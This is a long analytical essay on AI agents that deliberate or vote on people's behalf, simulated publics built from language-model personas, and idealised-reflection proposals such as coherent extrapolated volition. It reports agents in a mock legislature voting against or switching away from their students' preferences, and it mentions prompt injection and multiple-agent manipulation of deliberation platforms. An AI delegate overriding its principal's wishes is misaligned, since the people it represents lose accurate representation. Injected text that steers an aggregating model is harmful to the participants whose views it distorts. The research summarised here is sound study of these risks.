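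*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class that came closer to real delegation. Some 30 students voted on ten real shareholder proposals and later trained agents to vote for them. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two agents matched all ten votes. If every agent had had the same 62% chance on each vote, two or more perfect scores would occur less than 3% of the time, so some agents probably predicted their students' votes better than others. One of the two students whose agents scored perfectly had asked for the hardest questions the agent could come up with, and the other had told his agent to argue with him. All the agents ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might do better.

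An agent that bargains for someone needs to know more than how that person would vote. The class next put its agents in a mock legislature where they could trade votes for tokens and students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on an issue its student cared little about and spent the tokens on issues he cared about more, which pleased him. Another voted against all of its student's preferences. A third changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Few students had told their agents how strongly they felt about the issues or what they would be willing to trade.

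A large vote can still produce the right result when delegates make many mistakes, if those mistakes are random. Suppose 52% of a very large public supports a proposal. If each delegate has an independent 20% chance of voting the wrong way, measured support falls only to 51.2%, and the proposal still passes. But if delegates wrongly count 10% of supporters as opponents and make no mistakes the other way, support falls to 46.8% and the proposal fails.

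Findings on AI votes for absent citizens seem to conflict. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that artificial delegates produce results in line with full turnout. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) warns that inaccurate delegates can make majority votes much less reliable than votes under fairer counting methods. The findings may differ because an error shared by many delegates does the most damage in a close majority vote.

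### Signs of the model's own views

Habermolt's records give some reason to suspect shared errors. Low and colleagues compared the opinions in each debate using cosine similarity, which is calculated from numerical representations of texts and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

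An agent with little information about its user's view of a topic will probably write what its model would normally write. That is much the same for every user, so the opinions become more alike. Longer memories did not reduce this similarity. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were as uniform as the site's own, at 0.747. This makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation, but different models may share many of the same defaults.

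The comparison does not prove that agents misrepresented anyone. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, while the site's agents wrote 766 from memory, and the two sets did not come from the same people discussing the same topics. People who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Users of one website may also actually agree with each other, and two texts can share most of their wording while taking opposite sides. A better test would have agents write from memory, then interview the same users on the same topic and count how often the agents had stated the wrong position.

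### Why some delegates get more of what they want

Even if every delegate knew its user perfectly, some could still have more influence than others. Anthis and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, measured this in 5,947 simulated debates. In each, five agents representing invented personas discussed how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, and another agent wrote the group's budget. The researchers compared the result with what each persona wanted:

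similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|,

where pᵢ and gᵢ are the percentages that the persona and the group gave to priority *i*. If a persona wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gives 25 to each, the similarity is 80.

Agents got budgets closer to what their personas wanted if they were wordy or uncooperative, spoke later in a round, or stated their personas' wishes in numbers. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

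In a repeat with 6,000 debates, using only Google's Gemini models, every ten extra words per message moved the group's budget 0.36 points closer to the persona's. Each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness moved it 0.34 points closer, and speaking last instead of first moved it about 1.8 points closer.

These effects matter because the benefit of having an agent at all was also small. A group's budget was on average only 6.2 points closer to a member's wishes than the budgets of groups discussing the same topic without that member. If the effects of wordiness and uncooperativeness add up, the wordiest, least cooperative agents would have gained their personas about 9.5 points, and the tersest, most cooperative ones about 3. People with the same number of delegates would then have had very unequal influence.

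The choice of model mattered too. In the main experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four rival models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. Model choice also affected trading in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents spent a week trading goods on behalf of the company's employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models negotiated better prices, and people with weaker agents did not realise they were losing out. If better models cost more, richer citizens could buy better advocates. A convenor can prevent this by giving everyone the same model, but then any default views in that model affect everyone's delegate.

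### What the 68% and 82% measure

In the human part of the study, 746 Americans went through three processes in random order. In "direct discussion", the participant debated with four AI agents and no other people. In the delegate process, an agent interviewed the participant and debated on their behalf. In the third, an AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and mock interviews with four personas.

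Participants generally liked direct discussion most and the single AI least. The study's headline figures say how far delegates closed the gap:

share recovered = (delegates − single AI) ÷ (direct discussion − single AI).

Delegates recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% is a share of the gap, not the share of people who were satisfied or a measure of how well agents represented people compared with how well they could have represented themselves. Both figures depend on which questions the researchers used. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary between people.

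| Rating | Delegates' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The fairness figure is also imprecise. The share recovered could be anywhere from about 60% to slightly over 100%, given the study's margin of error for the difference between delegates and direct discussion. The direct discussion was a debate against four bots, which one participant found hard to keep up with. When the researchers asked how delegates would compare with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of whether a delegate could replace a seat in a citizens'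 assembly.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. They also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 13.9 points after the delegate process and 15.4 after direct discussion. None of the three processes simply asked people the same question twice, so some of the change may only reflect how unsteady their first answers were. The similar averages therefore don't show that people can get most of the benefit of deliberating by sending an agent.

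The study also found that participants whose agents were less cooperative liked delegation more, relative to direct discussion. One participant with an obliging agent complained that it got "steamrolled". In the simulations, less cooperative agents also got more of what their personas wanted. Users who learn this have good reason to tell their agents to be stubborn, which could lead to an arms race. The experiments varied each agent's instructions independently, so they do not show what a debate would be like if every user did this.

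### What people choose to tell their delegates

A delegate can use only what its person reveals. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to work out how much people will reveal when doing so takes effort. Each of two people has a true position θ on some scale, and the AI model has a default position μ. On average, a person's delegate takes the position

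λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two delegates' positions. Each person weighs the cost of revealing more against the harm of a decision further from what they want.

Suppose the default is 0 and both people want 3. Each person saves effort by relying on the other, so with the cost function from the paper's numerical examples, each delegate moves only two-thirds of the way to its person's true position, and the decision is 2. If one person wants 3 and the other wants −3, both reveal more to stop the other from winning. Their delegates move eight-ninths of the way, and the decision is 0, as it would have been in person.

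Delegates may therefore do worst for people who agree with one another but not with the model. In a town where nearly everyone held an unusual view, each resident could rely on the others to explain that view, and all the delegates would then understate it. Chen and colleagues' finding that nobody reveals everything is less informative, because they assume that complete disclosure is infinitely burdensome.

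Their model covers withholding information but not lying. Under simple averaging, a person can gain by lying. If one person wants to spend 60 and another wants to spend 40, honest reports give 50, but the first can get 60 by claiming to want 80. Exaggeration was less useful in Anthis and colleagues' simulations, where an AI writer drafted the budget instead of averaging. Agents told to exaggerate their personas' numbers did better than agents that gave no numbers, but no better than agents that gave honest ones.

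Other kinds of manipulation are harder to prevent. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys warn that someone could send several agents to a debate on Habermolt or push an agent towards an extreme position. Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which a participant writes text to manipulate the model that combines everyone's opinions. Verifying identities would stop the extra agents but not the injected text.

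### A trial run with shareholders

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose testing delegates on company votes first. People who own shares through a mutual fund usually let its managers vote for them. Some managers now let investors choose from a short list of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Under the proposal, an AI model trained on each investor's stated views would estimate the probability that they support a resolution. The fund would then calculate

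support = Σ vᵢPᵢ,

where Pᵢ is investor *i*'s probability of support and vᵢ is their share of the money in the fund. Investors would get a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and could correct their delegate.

The fund could also round each investor's probability to a yes or no before adding them up. If 100 equal investors each have a 60% chance of supporting a resolution, adding the probabilities gives 60% support, while rounding first gives 100%. This difference would change how the fund votes if it splits its votes in proportion to support, but not if it casts them all with the majority.

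Company votes are a sensible place to start, because investors have already handed their votes to a manager who knows little about them. An estimate of their own views could easily be an improvement, and an unhappy investor can usually sell. Citizens cannot leave their country so easily, and few would accept votes in proportion to wealth. Fulay and colleagues, who include Landemore, describe their scheme as mostly a way of adding up preferences, with no deliberation to change them, and they have not yet tested it.

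### Does instructing an agent give it authority?

When people appoint a lawyer or an estate agent, they give instructions, can dismiss the agent, and generally have to accept what the agent does within those instructions. An AI delegate can work the same way. Someone who has briefed her agent on nuclear power, read its contribution and left it unchanged has little ground to complain that nobody consulted her. This is an advantage over a citizens' assembly, where she has no link to any particular member.

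Most people do not use their delegates like this. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had posted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The site sends a weekly email highlighting a contribution that its software flags as possibly misrepresenting the user, but few users act on it. Correcting an agent's memory affects only future debates. Anything the agent has already said in similar debates stays until the user finds and edits it, so users with the most active agents have the most to correct.

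The 83 who changed nothing may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Low and Duys suspect that people do not check because nothing depends on the outcome. If so, they might check when the decision is binding. Vanguard's 2% is a reason to doubt this, since those votes were real.

If nobody checks what an agent decides, it matters whose judgement the agent uses when its instructions don't cover a question. *Training AI to Govern for Us* cites Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who told his voters that he owed them his judgement as well as his effort. But Burke's voters knew whose judgement they were getting and could vote him out. Low and Duys think that an agent whose user never corrects it comes to reflect the judgement of the company that built the underlying model. Nobody chose that company to represent them, and it might supply much of the judgement on every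 side of the debate.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens express and understand views, not speak on their behalf. Low and Duys reply that delegates are meant for decisions from which people are currently entirely absent, such as a tenants' committee vote that most residents hear about only afterwards. This is a good reply when the agents only advise, because the committee learns something and can still ask the residents. It is weaker when the agents' conclusion binds people, because inaccurate delegates could make it look as if everyone had taken part. Low and Duys accept that predicting what people want falls well short of a mandate to act for them.

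A convenor could make the delegates' authority much easier to justify by requiring each person to approve their agent's position before it counts. Giving everyone the same model, equal space and a random place in the speaking order would remove some of the unequal influence. But approving a position takes some of the time that delegates are supposed to save, and many people would probably never do it. The delegates' conclusion would need some other basis for authority over those people and over everyone who never had an agent.

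## Simulated publics built from people who were never asked

A convenor who cannot get people to brief and check their own AI agents could simulate the people too. A simulated public needs no invitations or interviews, and it can represent the many people who would have turned down a seat on a real panel. Its value depends on how closely it resembles the real public and on what the convenor uses it for.

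### From census to debate

People who build simulated publics usually start with population data, such as a census, and write a persona for each combination of traits they want to cover. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) distinguishes coarse personas based on a few demographic facts from detailed "digital twins" of particular people, which usually draw on long surveys or interviews. A prompt describes the persona to a language model, and the model answers a survey in character. For a debate, the software puts several personas in a group and runs several rounds. In each round, it shows each persona everything the others have written and asks for a short contribution. It surveys the personas before and after the debate.

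A government could use the results of a simulation to choose between designs for a real assembly, to collect arguments that a real assembly ought to hear, or to replace the assembly. Each use needs different evidence. A simulation that compares designs has to get the difference between them right, even if every opinion in it is somewhat inaccurate. One that collects arguments has to produce reasons that matter to real people, but it doesn't have to show how common each reason is. One that replaces an assembly has to start from the public's actual opinions and change them the way real discussion would.

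### Invented Koreans and real ones

Jang and colleagues, most of them at the Korean university KAIST, tested both requirements for replacing an assembly. They took 640 personas from a public collection of invented South Koreans, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each prompt gave a persona's demographic details and a written background. The personas chose between two positions on eight questions from national surveys of roughly 3,000 people each. The table shows the results for the study's main model, GPT-6-sol.

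| Position | Real respondents | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment even if growth slows | 68% | 90% |
| Enforce environmental law more strictly before relying on voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% |
| Adapt to climate change before switching energy sources | 70% | 97% |
| Develop renewable energy before recycling technology | 51% | 12% |
| Promote flexible work before raising parental-leave pay | 61% | 100% |
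| Expand childcare support before improving the curriculum | 58% | 79% |
| Give families tax breaks before cash | 56% | 11% |
| Ease limits on housing loans before reserving homes for families | 53% | 98% |

The personas' results differed from the public's by an average of 31 percentage points. They backed the same side as the public on five of the eight questions, but their majorities were far too large. Guessing a 50–50 split on every question would have been off by an average of only 9 points.

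The other five models missed by 23 to 31 points. With no persona at all, GPT-6-sol missed by 41 points. Adding sex, age, education and region cut the error to 30, and adding the written backgrounds did not reduce it further. The gap also stayed at around 30 points with the original questionnaires, with more random sampling of answers, and when American personas were compared with American polls.

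The personas also failed to show which groups favoured what. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. Real South Koreans aged 60 and over supported strict environmental enforcement slightly more than those under 30, while the older personas supported it less than the younger ones.

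#### Everyone in a group gives the same answer

Personas with the same traits also agree with each other far more often than similar real people do. Averages don't show this fault, which matters more to dissenters. When the researchers used the original environmental questionnaires, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two personas with the same traits.

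Part of the reason may be how models generate answers. If 60% of women in their thirties favour an option, that option is the most likely answer for each of them, so a simulation that always gives the most likely answer will show 100% support. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the average gap was still 31 points when the model could also give less likely answers.

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found a similar pattern in the United States. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A simulated public can therefore look diverse, with every region and age group present, while leaving out people who disagree with others in their group, whom a real lottery would sometimes pick.

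### Agents that change their minds on their own

To test whether discussion influenced the personas, Jang and colleagues put them in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona read the full transcript and added a few sentences. The researchers surveyed the personas privately before the debate and after every round. The personas increasingly responded to one another's points, and 41% to 50% of them, depending on the model, had switched sides by the end.

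The researchers then repeated the exercise as a "sealed monologue". The same agents wrote the same number of contributions, but each saw only its own earlier ones, so other agents could not have caused any change. Between 39% and 44% still switched sides, and the groups' final positions were nearly the same as after a debate. On housing, an average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6-sol agents favoured easier loans after a debate and 5.55 after monologues. The largest difference was on environmental enforcement, where 2.50 agents favoured strict enforcement after a debate and 1.95 after monologues. In five of the six models, the average difference across all questions was less than half an agent per group, even allowing for the margin of error.

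The agents seem to have drifted towards answers the model already favoured. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol groups ended up with similar answers whether all six agents began on one side, all six began on the other, or they were evenly split. Asking the survey question again, with no writing in between, changed 16% of that model's answers but left the groups close to evenly divided. Writing out reasons therefore seems to have caused much of the drift.

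Other agents did have some influence. For most models, individual groups differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the monologue, usually by less than one agent. People can also change their minds by thinking alone, so changing position without discussion does not by itself make agents unlike people. But in Fishkin's polls, information without discussion had little or no effect.

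The prompt influenced whether agents switched sides much more than the other agents did. When one added line reminded each GPT-6-sol agent of the side it had chosen, none switched. With a similar line, at most 27% of agents switched in any model, whether they had chosen their side or the researchers had assigned it. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore make the members of a simulated public more or less likely to change sides.

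Reading the transcript would not expose any of this. Two AI judges scored the monologues at least as highly as the debates for reasoning, respect and concern for the common good. On most measures, they also scored groups in which nobody changed sides as highly as groups in which someone did, or higher. These scores are rough, since two human annotators often disagreed with the judges and with each other, but they do not support the idea that a thoughtful-looking debate shows real persuasion.

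### Shin-Kori again, with 498 agents

The Korean reactor poll allowed a more direct test because a real panel had deliberated on the same question. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the commission's first survey, choosing records that matched the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. The prompts gave each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party but left out their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated in 83 groups of six.

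| Share of those taking a side who wanted to finish the reactors | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
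| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

Initial support in the simulated panels ranged from 29% to 89%, and only one model's figure was statistically compatible with the real panel's 57%. After the debates, all six simulated panels had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result.

When asked directly, all six models correctly named the option the real panel had recommended, so ignorance of what happened in 2017 does not explain the failure. The researchers also repeated the test with an invented plant name, in case memory of the outcome was affecting the answers. No model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away.

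In another test, agents read an argument against their own position, and the researchers changed only the source they named for it. When the prompt presented the argument as the agent's own last contribution, 93% of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. When it named no source, 75% did. The figure fell to 34% when the source was an expert and 18% when it was another participant. Other participants were the least persuasive source in five of the six models, although hearing from fellow citizens is supposed to be what makes a panel worth convening.

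In the rerun, when real groups differed by more than five points in their support for the reactors, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. Giving the agents each person's party probably helped. But their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their debate was much thinner than the real one. It had no expert sessions or moderators, and the agents read summaries of only about 340 Korean characters a side, a small fraction of what the panel had studied. Reading the summaries lowered support for the reactors in five of six models, so different summaries might have produced different final majorities. The thin debate can't explain the wrong starting opinions, because the researchers measured those before the agents read anything. Without individual records from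 the panel's later surveys, nobody can check whether particular agents changed as their human counterparts did. The debate experiments also covered only three policy areas in one country, and all six models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Larger models, or the same ones with extended reasoning on, might do better.

### Where simulations predict well

Language models have done much better at forecasting experiments. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments, involving almost 120,000 Americans, that showed different people different messages or questions. They used GPT-4, by then an old model, to simulate the respondents, and its predictions of which treatments would work best correlated strongly with the real results. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by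 Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and found the model at least as accurate as human forecasters. Accuracy remained high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results from its training data.

Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out that the predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. A high correlation can coexist with this error and with those in the Korean study. For example, a message might raise real support for a policy from 50% to 53%, while simulated support rises from 80% to 86%. The simulation gets the direction right but doubles the size of the effect, and it overstates support by at least 30 points throughout. If it made the same errors with every message, the predicted and real effects would still correlate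 perfectly.

Someone choosing between two messages can tolerate these errors, because only the difference between their results matters. But a panel decides by majority, so it matters a great deal whether support is 50% or 80%.

Deliberation also depends on how influences combine, which models predict less well than single influences. According to *The AI interviewer*, a separate attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In a discussion, an argument about safety may persuade someone who has just heard from a resident near the plant but irritate someone who has just heard from a campaigner.

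The ranking of groups by how accurately they are simulated can even reverse depending on whether the task is to predict their responses to a message or their opinions. Bickley notes that Ashokkumar's team found somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), however, reports that synthetic surveys were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults.

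#### Agents based on long interviews

Richer information about each person can make simulated answers more accurate. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes how Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents matched people's answers to a long-running American survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone gave the same answer 80% of the time, their agent would match them about 68% of the time.

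*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found less encouraging results when it compared people with twins built from more than 500 of their earlier answers, on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The average correlation was only 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The two results can be reconciled. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a twin that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time without showing who disagrees.

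Park's participants were interviewed at length about themselves, although not about every issue their agents later faced. An agent built from such an interview is closer to an AI delegate than to a persona built from census data, except that nobody has authorised it to speak for the participant.

Another promising approach is to train models on real responses. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants. In studies left out of the training data, this training brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of human answers.

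Simulated respondents are still less reliable on new questions. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, the survey firm that published the report, has a commercial interest in human respondents, but the pattern makes sense because models can learn from thousands of published polls on presidential approval. Governments tend to convene panels on questions that few people have considered, and models have the least data to learn from on those questions.

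### A laboratory for assembly design

Even a simulation that gets opinions wrong might help organisers design a better assembly. In *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues propose using simulated communities to test an assembly's rules before organisers use them with real people. They say explicitly that they do not want the simulations to replace those people.

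The case for simulated assemblies begins with how hard it is to experiment on real ones. Each real assembly has its own political setting, so nobody can repeat it exactly. Organisers learn whether a rule worked only after the event, too late to change it. Participants may behave differently because researchers are watching, and every trial costs money. A simulation could run the same assembly hundreds of times and vary one rule at a time.

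Novelli and colleagues use "digital twin" to mean a model of a whole community that keeps taking in new data about it. Its agents would have realistic ages, incomes and education. Records from online participation platforms would help set how often the agents speak, stay silent, drop out or change their minds. Before trusting the model, researchers would simulate a past event, such as a vote on part of a city's budget, and compare the result with what happened.

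Organisers could then ask whether a purely random draw loses too many people from minorities, or whether several short sessions work better than one long one. Novelli and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which repeated rounds of discussion had more effect than information alone, though each extra round added less and polarisation fell only slightly. They would not simulate what happens after an assembly, such as how the public receives its report, because that depends too much on local circumstances. They recommend using real surveys and records instead.

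The proposal is most convincing for recruitment, because whether people accept an invitation or drop out depends little on conversation, and organisers have records to learn from. Discussion rules are harder to test, because smaller groups or more active moderators can make a difference only if participants respond to one another. If simulated agents reach the same views after talking to themselves as they do after talking to each other, the simulation cannot show which arrangement helps people talk to each other.

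Novelli and colleagues recommend a check against a past event. The Shin-Kori rerun was close to such a check, and all six models failed it. Builders could adjust a model until it reproduced the Korean result, but they would then need to test it on other panels, not used for tuning, to show that it worked more generally.

Novelli and colleagues want to avoid surveillance by using invented personas with deliberately blurred traits instead of copies of individuals. But the most accurate agents so far were built from two-hour interviews with identifiable people, so protecting privacy this way may make the agents less accurate.

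Two of Novelli's co-authors have since worked on a study that simulates a place but uses real participants. For *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) built a digital twin of central Lausanne, Switzerland, and asked 200 online participants to vote on a street redesign that would add bike lanes and remove parking. Half read about it on a web page with pictures, and the others got the same facts through narrated 360-degree video. The video helped participants remember more and led them to give AI assistants more positive feedback on the project. A city could use this method before a real consultation to check whether its choice of format might favour one side.

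#### Arguments without proportions

A simulation has a lower standard to meet when it is used to collect arguments, because a good argument is useful whoever or whatever produces it. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) suggests staging debates between agents to explore the arguments on a policy before involving the public. In Jang and colleagues' debates, agents gave about two distinct reasons in their first contribution and four by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. The researchers think collecting arguments is the more promising use of simulation, but say they could not test it because their survey data recorded opinions and not arguments.

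The Shin-Kori panel's written answers would be a good test for simulated panellists, because they often raised local concerns that the official materials had hardly covered. If simulated panellists given the same materials raised these concerns too, organisers would have some reason to think that agents can find what a briefing leaves out. Organisers could do harm if they treated the simulated panel's list of concerns as complete when it had missed these.

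### If the simulation were accurate

Future simulations may predict deliberation well. Suppose a simulation had correctly forecast the conclusions of 50 real panels, and a government then asked it whether to finish building two reactors. Would someone who disagreed with the answer have any duty to accept it?

The case for saying yes follows from Fishkin's account of a panel's purpose. If a sample's conclusion counts because it shows what the public would think after deliberating, anything that shows this equally well should count equally. The simulation might show it better, because it would include people who never accept invitations. The convenor could also run it a hundred times with different speakers and briefings to learn how much the organisers' choices mattered, which would be far too expensive with human panels. Rejecting the result would then seem like insisting on counting ballots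 by hand after machines had proved more accurate.

That comparison fails in an important respect, because a counting machine counts votes that people have cast. The computer scientist Ben Recht distinguishes measuring something that exists from forecasting something that hasn't happened yet. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), he sees nothing wrong with predicting an election without talking to voters. The election then takes place, shows whether the forecast was right, and decides who governs. Someone who had predicted every past election correctly would still have no right to appoint the next winner, because that would take away voters' chance to do something unexpected. When a simulation replaces a panel, no deliberation follows that could prove the simulation wrong.

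A defender can fairly answer that most outsiders do not get to vote on a human panel's decision either, so nearly all South Koreans would have no more say in the panel than in the simulation. But panellists, unlike personas, could refuse to take part, complain publicly about a biased briefing, or tell their neighbours afterwards how the organisers had treated them. They are independent witnesses to the process, whereas the only witnesses to a simulation are the people who built and ran it, and they could run it a hundred times and publish the version they liked. Publishing the code and committing in advance to a single design would reduce that risk, but outsiders would still depend on experts to check the simulation.

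A simulation also includes people whether or not they want to take part. People who were never invited had no chance to decline, and they have not agreed to anything. Better software might predict more accurately what they would have agreed to, but it would not settle whether this hypothetical consent can take the place of actual agreement.

An accurate simulation is therefore evidence of what people would conclude, but accuracy alone doesn't give it a right to decide for them. Still, if a reliable simulation predicted that most people would turn against a policy after learning about it, the government should have to explain why it was going ahead, or put the question to a real panel. The reactors' opponents could reasonably treat a prediction against them as a reason to reconsider, but it wouldn't oblige them to stand aside.

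Even as evidence, a simulation needs checking against real people, because 50 correct forecasts do not guarantee a correct one on an unfamiliar issue. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka consider simulated answers too unreliable to replace human ones and study how to use them alongside human data. Pew goes further and excludes them from its polling, under a rule that Deane (2026) gives in *How Pew Research Center is* as "real people, not machines, answer our surveys". A convenor who wanted to use a simulation for advice could ask human panels a few of the same questions, chosen at random after the simulation had answered, and publish every disagreement.

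## Conclusions drawn from idealised or simulated reflection

A simulated panel is meant to predict what people would conclude after a few days of discussion. AI researchers and philosophers have proposed that a powerful AI, or society as a whole, act on what people would conclude after years or centuries of reflection. Nobody has built such a system. The proposals avoid two common objections to a panel, that it had too little time and heard too little evidence, so the remaining dispute is mainly about authority.

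### Three proposals

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what a superintelligent AI should aim for if its builders could make it aim for anything. He starts by distinguishing what people decide from what they want. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

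The AI would start by modelling the mind of every living person. It would estimate what each of us would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. In principle, this means adding knowledge to a person's simulated mind, giving them a year to think, and seeing what they would believe after fifty years of growing up. The condition about who we wish we were matters when people disapprove of their own desires. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but thinks hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once the hatred faded, his volition does not include the murder.

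The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree, or "cohere". A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so Yudkowsky does not mean a majority vote. He also thinks preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky doubts whether the starting program should contain these rules.

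The program would mainly work out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a legislature, a constitution or another AI. If people would not want their extrapolated wishes to govern them at all, the program should shut itself down. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky later restricted the idea to cases where builders are extremely confident they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

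Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gives a more precise definition with far fewer people in it. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable in place of a list of values. In Christiano's version, the AI's goal refers to a detailed model of one person, placed in a simulated environment with enormous computing power and as much time as they need. Whatever that person finally decides is valuable becomes the AI's goal. *Indirect decision theory* expresses the general idea as

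U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then picks the action *a* that maximises the expected value E[U(w) | do(a)]. It does not have to run the simulation, because it can reason about what the modelled person would say, much as people can predict some results of a calculation without doing it. Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

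The long reflection would be carried out by real people rather than idealised or simulated ones. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill suggest that society should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. MacAskill thinks the debate would be worth "many centuries", as Goldstein and Salib report in *Liberalism Forever* (2026).

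| Proposal | What goes in | What happens | What then governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Models of the minds of everyone alive | An AI estimates what they would want after learning and maturing, and where they would agree | Whatever system those shared wishes favour |
| Indirect normativity | A model of one person, with vast computing power and time | The AI predicts how that person would finally judge each possible outcome | An AI that pursues the outcomes the person would rate highest |
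| Long reflection | Real people over many generations | Public debate, with irreversible steps on hold | The choices society makes at the end |

Only the long reflection requires actual people to deliberate. But if it lasted centuries, nobody alive at the start would see it end, so today's public would bear the burden of waiting and have no part in the conclusion. The people who reached the conclusion would at least have to live with it, unlike a modelled person.

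### What agreement that nobody gave can do

A government that followed a system like Yudkowsky's could tell people that it was only doing what they would have agreed to. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to this kind of argument in response to John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would agree to in an imagined situation. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) quotes Dworkin's verdict that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If someone would have had good reasons to agree to a rule, those reasons may make it fair to enforce the rule, but the agreement itself never happened, so it adds nothing to them. For example, if a farmer would have sold a field last year for a fair price, that does not entitle anyone to take the field today, even if they pay that price.

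Stark replies that the objection does not apply to moral principles in general. People have a duty not to harm one another whether or not they agreed to it, so a theory can use imagined agreement to work out such duties even if that agreement binds no one. If an idealised panel concluded that torture is wrong, the conclusion would still apply to people who withheld their consent. The South Korean reactors are a harder case, because either choice was reasonable and somebody needed the right to make it.

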